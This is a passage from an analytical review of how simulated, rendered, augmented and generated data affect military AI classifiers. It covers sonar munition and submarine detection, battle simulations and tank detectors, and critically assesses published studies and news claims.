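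The size of the reality gap depended on how the team presented the data to the network. With sonar images, which show where the echoes come from, the network did only slightly worse on measured dummies than on simulated ones. It did substantially worse on the measured dummies when the team turned the same recordings into frequency-angle plots, which show how strongly the object responds at each frequency from each direction.

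Heslinga and colleagues point out that the images have a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the plots and a lower information entropy, meaning their pixel values are more predictable. The physics suggests another reason. An image combines sound from many frequencies, so an error at one of them hardly shows, whereas a frequency-angle plot displays each resonance separately. Resonances depend on the object's material, its filling and the surrounding sediment. If a simulated cylinder is 2% too large in every dimension, its outline grows by at most 2 cm, but a 20 kHz resonance drops to about 19.6 kHz. The sonar also records each object from a limited range of angles as it passes, which distorts the plots further.

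The most informative view of an object is also the hardest to simulate. Resonances carry information about what the object is made of, which could help distinguish a munition from a rock of the same shape.

All the targets in the training set were simulated and all the clutter was measured. The network could therefore have used traces of the simulation as a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in a dataset but is not a property of the object. It can't have relied on them much in the images, or it would have missed the measured dummies, but it may have done so in the plots. The image test was also run under favourable conditions, because the team knew the exact dimensions and materials of both dummies, and 15 images are too few to support much of a conclusion about the solid cylinder alone.

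### Classifying echoes in unfamiliar water

Navies hunt submarines with low-frequency active sonar, which can detect objects many kilometres away. Over such distances, the water matters more than it does for a sonar passing just above a harbour floor. *Evaluation of a machine learning approach for underwater target classification*, a TNO study by Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues (2024), measured how much a classifier's performance drops in water that was absent from its training data.

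The team simulated four environments that differ mainly in how the speed of sound changes with depth. Three were shallow, one with a constant sound speed, one with a winter pattern and one with a summer pattern. The fourth was deep ocean. Four kinds of sediment and five water depths for each environment gave 80 combinations. The team added 1,200 echoes to each combination: 600 from air-filled steel spheres, as stand-ins for submarines, and 600 from solid granite spheres, as stand-ins for clutter. All the spheres were 10 metres across and lay between 2 and 15 km from the sonar.

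Kuijf and colleagues compared a classifier trained without any data from the test environment, the same classifier fine-tuned on a little data from that environment, and a new classifier trained only on data from that environment. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen steel sphere a higher target score than a randomly chosen granite one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows selected results for the best of their three classifier types, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole reading.

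| Test condition | Absent from training | Absent, then fine-tuned | Trained on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, constant sound speed | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Shallow, winter | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shallow, summer | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Deep ocean | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coarse clay seabed | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Very coarse sand seabed | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 100 m deep | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
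| 1,500 m deep | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Training on more echoes did not make up for training on different waters. Classifiers trained on a single water had at most 720 echoes, while those tested on an unfamiliar sound-speed pattern had trained on up to 43,200 echoes from 60 other waters. The classifiers with more data still scored lower for all four patterns. The simplest type, a support vector machine, scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on unfamiliar patterns, which is little better than guessing.

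Most of the variation between waters probably comes from multipath, in which an echo arrives both directly and by bouncing off the surface or the seabed. In deep water these routes differ so much in length that the echoes arrive separately, but in shallow water the echoes overlap and blur the pattern that distinguishes steel from granite. A clay seabed absorbs much of the sound that hits it, leaving mainly the direct echo, while sand reflects more.

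In their summary of the study, Heslinga and colleagues write that classifiers trained without data from the test environment consistently did worst. For the convolutional network, this holds for the sound-speed patterns and sediments but not for every depth. At 1,500 metres, it scored higher without data from that depth than with it. One likely reason is that the training set still included depths of 1,000 and 2,000 metres, where conditions were similar. Neighbouring depths did not help in the same way at 100 metres, where the network scored 0.68 without data from that depth and 0.81 when trained only on data from that depth.

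The study measures the effect of changing the water but not the reality gap, because the same programs simulated both the training and test echoes. The team acknowledges that its spheres and environments lack the imperfections of measured data. The team also scored only the echoes that the sonar's detector had picked up, so the AUC leaves out missed targets. The placement of the spheres may also have made the task easier, because the steel ones floated at random depths and the granite ones always sat near the bottom. A classifier could therefore partly separate them by position rather than material, which would not work for a submarine resting on the seabed.

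Kuijf and colleagues propose that a ship could simulate target echoes for the water it is in, insert them into its own recordings and fine-tune the classifier on the spot. This seems sensible, but the simulator in the experiment used the exact properties of the test environment. A ship has only a few temperature measurements and a sediment chart. If those lead to a 3 dB error in transmission loss, fine-tuning would adapt the classifier to the wrong conditions, and the gains in the table would shrink by an unknown amount.

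Other work also suggests that water conditions affect accuracy. In *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*, Pfau, a US Navy submariner, cites Brigham Young University research on classifying the type of seabed from the sound of a moving source. Changes in the sound-speed profile shifted accuracy by up to 20 percent. Pfau concludes that every recording should come with details of the place, season and sensor, so that engineers can see which conditions are missing.

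Pfau focuses mainly on passive sonar, which submarines prefer because it gives off no sound. Passive signals are harder to simulate in one respect, because an active sonar echo starts from a known pulse, while a ship's noise comes from its propeller, engines and pumps all at once. The simulations that Pfau cites covered only five separate frequencies. A convincing simulation of a ship would need many more, plus the continuous noise between them.

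### Telling simulated images from measured ones

Training a network to tell simulated data from measured data can give a rough estimate of D, the divergence between the two in Ben-David's bound. If the network can't tell them apart, a classifier of the same design probably can't either.

In *Utility of modeling and simulation in data-starved scenarios*, Park, Williams and colleagues simulated sonar images of lobster traps. They had plenty of measured sonar images of the traps, and a wire cage is complicated enough to challenge a simulator. A laser scan of a real trap gave a realistic model but took a lot of work to clean up, so the team drew the traps on a computer instead. They then bent the modeled wires by up to 2 cm, because traps used for years are not straight, and added background noise, a slightly wrong speed of sound and small unplanned movements of the sonar to the simulation.

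The dents made a large difference in a plot of the image's spatial frequencies. An undamaged simulated trap produced a few clean, isolated lines, while a dented one produced the same smeared pattern as traps measured at sea.

The team trained three small networks on 650 measured and 231 simulated images and tested them on another 345 measured and 252 simulated images. Each network first averaged the pixels over a different distance, which limited the finest detail it could use to 1.5, 6 or 15 cm. The less detail a network could use, the worse it distinguished simulated from measured traps. Covering the background made the task somewhat harder, and covering the trap made it harder still. Most of the detectable difference therefore lay in the trap itself, even with dents.

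Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, separated the object from its background more cleanly by running the experiment in air. They mounted a loudspeaker and four microphones on a 5-metre rail and imaged solid plastic spheres, each about 10 cm across, on a flat board. For a rough background, they covered the board with plastic pellets. Working in air let them control the position of everything, so they could place a simulated sphere on a measured background or a measured sphere on a simulated one. They made 32 scenes of each kind.

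They then trained 14 networks of different sizes to tell simulated images from measured ones, and converted each network's AUC into a fidelity score

α = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the AUC.

A score of 0 means the network separates the two kinds of image perfectly, and 1 means it can only guess. Even an AUC of 0.9 gives a score of 0.47, while an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.08.

Simulated spheres on the bare board scored low because most of the networks recognised them almost without error. Blanford and Williams suspect that the formula for the sphere's echo, which treats the plastic as perfectly rigid and smooth, contributed to this, as did the loudspeaker model, which used the beam pattern measured at 10 kHz across the whole 10 to 30 kHz band. Simulated backgrounds on their own mostly scored below 0.1, equivalent to an AUC above 0.98.

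Simulations scored higher when the images were more complicated. When Blanford and Williams put simulated and measured spheres on the same measured background, most networks had more trouble telling the spheres apart, although the simulation of the sphere had not changed. Simulated backgrounds also scored higher with a measured sphere on top. They conclude that cruder simulations may be good enough for complex scenes.

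That may be too hopeful. A busy background can hide a simulator's mistakes, but it can also hide the details a classifier needs to recognise the object. The experiment tested whether networks could tell simulated from measured images, not whether simulated images make good training data, which Blanford and Williams left for later work. They also point out that a simulation might be useful for training even if a network can identify it as one.

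### Mixing simulated and measured targets

Park and colleagues did test how simulated data affected training. Their classifiers had to distinguish lobster traps from more than 286,000 pieces of clutter measured at four sites in the United States. The training set always contained 400 traps. The team varied how many of these were measured, from none to all 400, and simulated the rest. For comparison, it also trained classifiers on the measured traps alone. All the tests used measured images, with clutter from a site not used in training.

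Classifiers trained on 400 measured traps did best in every case. Adding simulated traps helped only the smaller networks, and generally only when the training set had four measured traps or none. The comparison with none is hardly fair, because a network without simulated traps then has no examples of a trap at all. In the larger networks, adding simulated traps gave worse results than training on the few measured traps alone.

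Even the deepest network was small, with 3,941 adjustable parameters, while networks for ordinary photographs often have tens of millions. If simulated traps can harm a network that small, a developer can't assume that a bigger one will do better.

Park and colleagues attribute the harm to their simulation's limited fidelity and expect better simulations to help with larger measured sets. The make-up of the training set may also have contributed. All the clutter was measured and most of the traps were simulated, so a network with enough capacity could treat signs of simulation as evidence of a trap. It could then miss the measured traps in the test, which lack those signs. A developer could test this explanation by adding simulated clutter to the training set.

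The comparison also favours measured data because about 85% of the measured traps came from a single site, and the team divided them between training and test sets. The measured training traps therefore matched the test traps in location as well as in realism. Their advantage over simulated traps might be smaller in a new location.

These results look worse than TNO's for dummy munitions, but much of the difference comes from the objects. A smooth cylinder of known size is far easier to simulate than a battered wire cage. TNO also used a low-frequency sonar, which shows less detail than the high-frequency sonar that recorded the traps. Coarse images probably hide some of the simulator's errors, as averaging the pixels did for the lobster traps.

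### From echoes to encounters

A simulated encounter adds movement and decisions to simulated echoes. *Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that engineers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an built for an underwater drone that hunts submarines. Separate modules handle launch, wire guidance, submarine detection, search and pursuit, and attack. The user enters both sides' starting positions and the acoustic conditions, and the program simulates the engagement.

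Any error in the simulated acoustic conditions carries over into the outcome and can grow. Suppose that in a simulation, a helicopter's sonar buoys search an area six times, each time with an independent 40% chance of detecting the submarine. The submarine escapes all six searches with a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If an error of 3 dB in each direction has made the simulator overstate each buoy's range by a factor of 1.4, the real buoys cover only half the area. The chance of detection per search then drops to about 20%, and the submarine escapes with a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

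Treating the searches as independent assumes that the submarine's crew won't react to earlier ones. A crew that hears the first buoys splash into the water or send out a pulse may turn away, slow down or hide below a layer of water that bends sound upwards. The chance of detection in later searches then depends on what the crew has learned. A simulation needs a rule for how crews react, and its author usually has to invent one because real crews keep their tactics secret.

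A computer can simulate thousands of encounters overnight, which makes the resulting percentage look precise, but repetition reduces only random error. If the simulated submarine always zigzags when it should lie still, a million runs will give a very accurate answer only for a submarine that zigzags. A search program tuned in the same simulation can increase the error by exploiting patterns in the simulated submarine's behavior.

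### The 5% chance of escape

A new, widely reported Chinese system uses AI to hunt submarines. It combines readings from helicopter-dropped buoys, underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and salinity of the water. A team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute presented it in August 2025 in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. According to *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, Chen's article in the South China Morning Post that September, only one submarine in 20 would be likely to escape detection and attack.

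In the researchers' computer simulations, the system located and tracked the submarine in around 95% of cases, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) and Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* also attribute the result to simulations. Readers could easily mistake the list of sensors the system would use at sea for a list of the measurements behind the 95%.

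According to heise online, the simulated submarines used zigzag courses, resting positions and decoys to try to escape, but these made no difference to the result. This is a better test than one against a submarine on a straight course, but it covers only tactics that the researchers thought of. Neither heise online nor DW gives the number of simulated encounters, the loudness of the submarines or the rate of false alarms. A system that raises the alarm at every whale and wreck could also find 95% of submarines, but its operators would waste torpedoes on false targets.

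If the system locates 95% of submarines, only 5% escape if every submarine it locates is lost. heise online's reasoning is that surface ships can target a submarine precisely once the system has found it. But weapons can miss, and if 70% of attacks succeeded, for instance, about a third of the submarines would survive (1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335).

The study therefore gives one search program's success rate against simulated submarines, not the chance that a real American or British submarine would escape. Further simulation couldn't supply that without measured data to check against. Paul Schmitt, who is affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could help crews evaluate data from many sensors. He considered the idea of a fully networked, AI-controlled system optimistic for now, given the complexity of the underwater environment and the constant race between submarines and the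 technology used to find them.

In *Statement for the Record*, written for a US congressional commission on China, Erickson (2026) calls China's anti-submarine warfare abilities uneven but improving. China is building up layers of sensors within the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo. Erickson judges China's abilities to be significantly more limited beyond the chain. This is an expert's assessment rather than a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with a 5% chance of escape in the open Pacific.

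A second Chinese study from 2025 makes more use of measured data, although exactly how is unclear. Researchers from the Chinese navy's armament department and the China State Shipbuilding Corporation trained a classifier to help fast torpedoes distinguish submarines from decoys. According to Asianet Newsable, they used classified recordings from torpedo test ranges to simulate the bubbles and turbulence around real and fake submarines. A GAN then produced further signals for training. The classifier's accuracy against the most advanced decoys rose from 61.3% to more than 80%, and was as high as 92.2% in what the report calls real-time torpedo conditions.

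The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025) reports the 92.2% as an average from the researchers' tests on torpedo-range data. If so, this is stronger evidence than a purely simulated result. But if the same recordings were used both to create the simulated training signals and to test the system, the score is probably too high. A GAN would not solve that problem because, as Blanford and Williams note, it interpolates and extrapolates from existing examples without adding new information. The most useful test would use a newly designed decoy that behaves unlike any on the test range.

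### How realistic simulated movement must be

Developers can check simulated behaviour against a recording if they have one. Heslinga and colleagues did so for a battle on land. The Dutch army trains soldiers with lasers and sensors in place of ammunition, and the system logs everyone's position. The team used the log of one exercise in Marnehuizen, a village built for training, where attacking troops cleared the houses one by one over 20 hours. The log covers 96 participants, including vehicles and the defenders.

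The team also wrote a simple simulation of the same battle. The attackers move towards the defenders and secure the closest building on the way, while the defenders wander at random. Both sides fire when they see each other. The team produced many versions of the simulation, some more realistic than others, by changing how far soldiers can see, how fast they move and how often their shots hit.

To measure realism, the team compared the paths of simulated soldiers with those in the log. Its program pairs points on two paths to minimize the total mismatch in distance and timing, and the team could vary the weight of each. The team then used the data from each simulator to train a basic planning aid, a linear formula that predicts the time remaining in the battle from the number of houses secured, and compared the predictions with the actual exercise.

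Simulators with more realistic paths tended to produce better predictions. The rank correlation between realism and accuracy was positive for every weighting of location against timing, and it was highest when realism depended almost entirely on where the soldiers went rather than when. For this task, errors in the soldiers' speed therefore seem to do less harm than errors in their route.

But the correlations were fairly low, which the team attributes partly to random events that can make two simulated battles diverge. The team also used the same exercise to measure the realism of the paths and to score the predictions. A simulator that happened to resemble that day would do well on both measures, even if it predicted the next battle poorly. The team acknowledges that one exercise is not enough to rule out such overfitting and presents the work as exploratory.

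The ranking of route over timing may not hold for submarines. A soldier's route through a village is limited by streets and walls, but a submarine can move in three dimensions, and a crew that turns ten minutes too late may already be inside a buoy's range. To repeat the test at sea, a navy would need recorded tracks of submarines trying to escape. It could get these from exercises with its own boats, but would have to assume that an adversary's crews manoeuvre the same way.

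## Rendered pictures, altered copies and generated images

A developer with too few photographs of a vehicle can render images from a 3D model, alter existing photographs, or produce new images with a generative model. Each method can help, but all are poor substitutes for more real photographs. In one set of experiments, adding 12,000 rendered images helped about as much as adding six photographs of each vehicle.

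### Rendering a vehicle

Rendering means computing the picture a camera would take of a 3D model. A rendering program starts from the same kind of model as a radar simulator but simulates light instead of radio pulses. Developers often use Blender, a free 3D graphics program, or a game engine such as Unreal Engine, which is faster but usually simplifies the physics of light more.

*Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen, 2026) describes a pipeline from the Danish software company Systematic. The pipeline loads a landscape with boulders, bushes and trees, and surrounds it with a panoramic photograph that also lights the scene. It then loads one of ten vehicle models and turns the turret to a random angle. To place the vehicle, it picks a random point, casts a ray straight down to find the ground, and tries again if the slope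 is steeper than 30 degrees. It casts another 25 rays under the vehicle to find the average slope, and tilts the vehicle to match.

The camera distance follows from how large the vehicle should appear:

distance = vehicle height × focal length in pixels / desired height in pixels.

For a picture 1,080 pixels high with a vertical field of view of 30 degrees, the focal length is 540 / tan 15°, or about 2,015 pixels. A vehicle 2.4 metres high fills a fifth of the picture's height (216 pixels) at about 22 metres. The program varies the distance, moves the camera to a random angle around the vehicle and shifts the vehicle off centre. Blender then traces 128 light rays for every pixel. The program can also compute the box around the vehicle from the positions of its parts, so a human labeller doesn't have to draw it.

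Rendering for a thermal camera is harder because the program needs the temperature of every surface, which depends on how long the engine has run, where the sun has been and how strong the wind is. Training on rendered infrared images has still worked in some cases. Heslinga and colleagues cite two studies that used only such images for training. Moate and colleagues trained a network to detect vehicles in 2018, and Westlake and colleagues trained one to detect ships in 2020 and reported high accuracy on real images. In 2024, Spell and colleagues found that a mix of real and simulated infrared images worked better than real ones alone.

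### Scoring a detector

Most experiments with vehicle photographs use object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and assign it a class. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), for which a box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box in the labelled data. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5, because the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds.

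To find the average precision for tanks, the scoring program sorts the tank boxes by the detector's confidence and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real tanks found so far. Suppose the test photographs contain four tanks and the detector draws five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision at those boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed tank counts as 0. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all classes.

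A looser version, mAP50, counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The stricter version averages the score over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes slightly out of place also lower it. Neither is the percentage of vehicles the detector gets right.

### TNO's vehicle experiments

Heslinga and colleagues at TNO started with four vehicles that look quite different: a scout car, a troop carrier, a howitzer and a truck. They rendered 800 images of each in Blender, using 100 background scenes, distances of 10 to 100 metres and every horizontal viewing direction. They also varied each vehicle's subtype, paint, tilt and configuration. A detector trained only on these images scored an mAP of 0.76 and an mAP50 of 0.95 on real photographs.

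The team then reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by using 4 scenes instead of 100, or only 4 viewing directions, 3 distances or a single paint texture. Every reduction lowered the score, and so did cutting the number of images per class from 800 to 100. Results with a single subtype per class were erratic, probably because some of the 3D models were better than others.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which adding variation to the pictures helped more than making them look realistic. But variation was not enough when TNO extended the task to 15 classes, including several tanks, howitzers and troop carriers that resemble one another. Training on rendered images alone gave an mAP of 0.338, which the team considered too low for practical use.

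The team then mixed in a few real photographs of each vehicle. *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for two detectors. Mask R-CNN is a conventional design, trained beforehand on a general collection of labelled photographs. Grounding DINO is a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, in this case pictures paired with text. The table shows the stricter mAP.

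| Real photographs per class | Mask R-CNN, real only | Mask R-CNN, with 800 rendered per class | Grounding DINO, real only | Grounding DINO, with 800 rendered per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.338 | – | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.559 | 0.237 | 0.529 |
| 8 | 0.554 | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.802 |
| 24 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.901 |

Mask R-CNN scored about the same when trained on eight photographs per class as on two photographs and 800 rendered images per class. The 12,000 rendered images therefore replaced only about six photographs per class, or 90 in total. Rendering that many images makes sense for a vehicle nobody can get near, but not for one that someone could easily photograph. Some classes also scored below the average. With two photographs per class and the rendered images, Mask R-CNN still recognised only 26% of Leopard tanks, up from 3% without the rendered images.

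A cheaper set of rendered images, with little variation, helped less. Mask R-CNN trained on this set alone reached an mAP of 0.192, and adding the set to 24 photographs per class made almost no difference (0.721 against 0.722).

Researchers do not know why so few photographs help so much. Heslinga and colleagues suspect that the 3D models lack the small details that separate similar vehicles. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real photographs may also stop the network from relying on shortcuts that exist only in rendered pictures. They also cite Ljungqvist and colleagues, who found that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on rendered images mainly in their last layers, where the network combines simple features such as edges into whole objects. A few photographs might be enough to correct how the network combines features without changing the features themselves.

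If missing details are the problem, developers need to find out which ones matter. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) proposes identifying them with tools that explain a detector's decisions, but its results are only a proof of concept.

The TNO team plotted the internal representations of a detector trained on rendered images and 24 photographs per class. The real and rendered pictures formed clearly separate groups, but the detector still scored 0.762 on the real ones, so it did not have to represent both kinds alike to reach that score.

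All 449 test photographs came from the internet, not from a military sensor, and most were close-ups in which the vehicle is large and easy to find. A drone or a gun sight is more likely to record a vehicle as a small, blurred shape half hidden by trees. The scores therefore mainly measure the ability to tell a Leopard from an Abrams in a clear picture, and are little guide to how well either tank could be found at two kilometres.

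### What an altered copy assumes

Altering existing images takes almost no effort, and developers do it for every kind of sensor. The training program usually makes new changes each time it loads an image. Systematic's program mirrors half of its pictures left to right. It also randomly shifts them, enlarges or shrinks them by up to 20%, rotates them by up to 15 degrees, changes their brightness and colour, and adds blur, noise or compression.

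A program that trains a network on altered copies of an image teaches it to give each copy the original's label. That label is right only if the copy is still a plausible sensor reading of an object in the same class. Training doesn't check this, so the developer has to know the sensor well enough to judge which alterations are plausible.

Mirroring a photograph is usually harmless. It moves a T-72's exhaust from the left side of the hull to the right and reverses any number painted on the turret, but the vehicle still looks like a tank. Mirroring a radar image can do more harm, depending on the axis. One axis is range, the distance from the radar, and the other is position along the flight path. A vehicle blocks the radar pulses, so its shadow falls on the side away from the radar. Flipping the image along the range axis puts the shadow on the side facing the radar, which cannot happen in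 a real image. A network trained on such images may learn to ignore the shadow, although its length is a clue to the vehicle's height. Flipping along the flight path is safer because the shadow stays on the far side and the image resembles one of a mirrored vehicle at a mirrored heading.

The effect of resizing also depends on the sensor. Resizing a photograph imitates a change of distance. In a radar or sonar image, each pixel covers a fixed distance on the ground, so shrinking a 7-metre vehicle by 20% makes it 5.6 metres long, which may be the length of a vehicle in another class. Rotating a radar image by 90 degrees moves the shadow to the wrong place. Flipping a sonar frequency-angle plot along its frequency axis turns low resonances into high ones. Heslinga and colleagues warn that the usual alterations may not suit sonar.

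Even blur and noise can change which label a picture should have. If a distant tank is 15 pixels long and its gun is one pixel thick, blurring over 7 pixels can erase the gun. The label is still "tank", but the picture could now show a troop carrier. A developer who blurs too much trains the network to be confident even when the picture lacks the detail needed to identify the vehicle.

Developers can also cut an object out and paste it onto another background. *Aircraft detection from satellite imagery using synthetic data* (2024) describes a dataset made this way from 3D models of 31 aircraft types, with 27,375 aircraft laid over 5,000 satellite images. This method relies on an object looking the same wherever it stands. That is roughly true of an aircraft photographed from directly above, if the shadows match, but less true of a tank in wet snow, because the snow reflects light onto the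 hull and sticks to the tracks.

Some methods combine several images. Mosaic arranges parts of different pictures in a grid, which weakens any link between an object and its usual background. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same ratio. Rendered images tend to have less varied fine texture than photographs, and a method called PASTA addresses this. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, it randomly changes the strength of each spatial frequency but leaves the phase alone, because the phase carries most of the information about shape. Detectors trained on the altered renderings did significantly better on real images.

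### Why copies help without adding observations

No alteration can reveal the back of a vehicle that was only ever photographed from the front. Suppose a developer wants to estimate some feature of a class, such as how dark a T-72's hull looks. It varies between photographs partly because the vehicles differ, with variance V, and partly because of conditions that the copies redraw at random, such as exposure, with variance C. With n photographs of different vehicles and m copies of each, the variance of the average is

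V/n + C/(nm).

More copies shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first alone. Only photographs of more vehicles reduce V/n.

Altered copies are still useful because training repeats the same pictures so often. When TNO trained Mask R-CNN on 30 photographs, two per class, it processed 720,000 images in all, so each photograph came up 24,000 times. Without alterations, the network could lower its loss by memorising the photographs' exact pixels. Random changes to brightness, position and size make that harder and favour patterns that remain recognisable, such as the outline of a turret. Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024) found that adding newer methods such as mixup to traditional flips and crops improved detectors trained on synthetic colour images and tested on real ones.

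### What a generated image adds

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the noise the network predicts in steps, guided by a written description.

Because the model was pretrained on huge numbers of ordinary pictures, it can generate fog, mud, low winter sun and many kinds of forest, which an altered copy cannot supply. Pretraining provides much less information about particular military vehicles. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) note in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* that current models can draw a convincing "four-wheeled armed reconnaissance vehicle" but lack the details that distinguish one type from another.

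Generated images may also be worse training data than the real images the generator was trained on. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a comparison involving the generator Stable Diffusion and LAION-2B, the image collection used to train it. Classifiers trained on generated images consistently did worse than those trained on relevant real images retrieved from that collection. A developer who wants pictures of a common vehicle should therefore probably search for real ones before generating any.

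For rarer vehicles, the developer can adapt the generator to a few photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO did this for FLUX, a text-to-image model, with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each original table of parameters W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model uses

W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. With 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A, the correction has only 192,000, few enough to adjust with very little data. The team trained a separate correction for each of the 15 vehicles, using 8 or 24 photographs, and generated 150 images per vehicle.

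The adapted model still failed to follow a description that asked for a Boxer troop carrier in three-quarter view, partly hidden behind boulders. Many other images also defaulted to a frontal or slightly angled view. The team then gave the generator an outline of the vehicle, traced from a rendered 3D model, which fixed the viewpoint. But this requires a 3D model of the vehicle, and the main attraction of generated images is that they do not need one.

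Wrong equipment is a more serious fault because it can make the label false. Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, sorted their generated tank images by hand but kept some tanks without a main gun because flawless images were too hard to produce. That may do little harm when the only class is "tank". But if a generator gives a Leopard the turret of an Abrams, every such image trains the detector to confuse the two. TNO labelled each image with the vehicle the generator had been adapted to, so no one had to confirm that the image showed that vehicle.

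Generative models can also turn visible-light pictures into thermal ones, as Vo and colleagues did for ships in 2024. A colour photograph of a parked tank seldom shows whether its engine is warm, so the model has to fill in a plausible temperature, and it may use the same one every time. The resulting image may still look convincing.

### Mixing real, rendered and generated images

Felter and colleagues at the US Military Academy at West Point compared Unreal Engine with Stable Diffusion as sources of synthetic images for training tank detectors. Their real training set had 508 aerial images of tanks, mostly from the war in Ukraine. They added either 1,254 frames from Unreal Engine videos or 810 images generated with Stable Diffusion. On 183 real test images, the mAP50 was 0.719 with the Unreal Engine frames and 0.700 with the generated images. The team reports a gain of roughly 10% from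 either. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards worked almost as well as mixing them. The reverse order brought no significant improvement, probably because the later synthetic images undid some of what the network had learned from the real ones.

The comparison does not settle which source is better. A difference of 0.019 on 183 images could easily be chance, and the generated images did better on the validation set in most of the tests. The Unreal Engine set was also 50% larger than the generated set. The team trained every detector for the same number of passes through its training set, so a detector with Unreal Engine frames processed 3.5 times as many images as one trained on real images alone. Some of the 10% gain may come from this longer training.

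In 2026, Fokkinga and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using the same 449 internet photographs as TNO's earlier tests. They trained each detector three times, used 150 rendered or generated images per class, and balanced the sources so that each had about equal weight. The table gives the average mAP50.

| Training images | With 8 real photographs per class | With 24 real photographs per class |
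|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| Generated only | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Real and generated | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Real and rendered | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Real, rendered and generated | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| Real, rendered and generated from outlines | 0.827 | 0.893 |

A detector trained only on rendered images scored 0.266, well below one trained only on generated images. The comparison favors generated images, because the generator had been adapted to real photographs of each vehicle. It is more informative to compare the generated images with the eight photographs used to adapt the generator, and a detector trained directly on those photographs did better. Rendered images helped more than generated ones when added to real photographs, probably because the rendered images covered more viewpoints.

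When the training set already included rendered images, adding ordinary generated images raised the score by only 0.013 with 8 photographs per class and 0.005 with 24. Adding images generated from outlines raised it by 0.049 with 8 photographs, well beyond the spread between runs, and by 0.014 with 24, about the same as that spread.

The scores with eight photographs are probably higher than a developer with only eight would get, because the team used another ten real photographs per class to choose the best version of each detector. The team did this for every row, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

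Rendered images can also make detectors worse. Berndt and colleagues trained detectors on 21 to 420 real photographs, with and without 420 rendered images, and tested them on 320 real photographs. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Real photographs | F1, real only | F1, with 420 rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 32% | 57% |
| 42 | 35% | 53% |
| 105 | 70% | 80% |
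| 210 | 64% | 69% |
| 420 | 76% | 65% |

Adding rendered images to the full set of 420 photographs reduced the number of vehicles found from 688 to 521, out of 1,079. Berndt and colleagues conclude that synthetic images help less, and eventually hurt, as the amount of real data grows. The trend in the first four rows agrees with TNO's results, but the reversal in the last row needs more evidence. The team reports one result per setting, and chance differences between runs seem to be large, because doubling the real photographs from 105 to 210 also lowered the score of the detector trained on real images alone.

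The training schedule may explain part of the reversal. Every detector processed 25,000 images during training, so it saw each photograph about 60 times when it trained on photographs alone, but only about 30 times when rendered images were added. False alarms also fell, from 49 to 15, so the detector trained with rendered images may have assigned lower confidence to its boxes. A lower confidence threshold might have recovered some of the missed vehicles. TNO's detectors, which trained on equal shares of real and rendered images, showed no such loss with 360 photographs.

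### Whether foundation models reduce the need

With enough photographs, using a foundation model can improve detection more than adding a large set of rendered images. In Heslinga and colleagues' table, Grounding DINO scored 0.856 with 24 photographs per class and no rendered images, while Mask R-CNN scored 0.762 with the same photographs and 12,000 rendered images. Grounding DINO's mAP50 on photographs alone was 0.902, slightly above the best result in TNO's 2026 comparison on the same test set. The 2026 detector also used a pretrained foundation model, DINOv2, as its first stage, so the choice of foundation model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between rendered and generated images.

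Despite its broad pretraining, Grounding DINO gained at least as much from rendered images as Mask R-CNN did. With 24 photographs per class, the rendered images raised mAP by 0.045 for Grounding DINO and 0.040 for Mask R-CNN. With eight photographs per class, the gains were 0.162 and 0.137. Broad pretraining evidently did not supply the same information as pictures of the particular vehicle from many sides.

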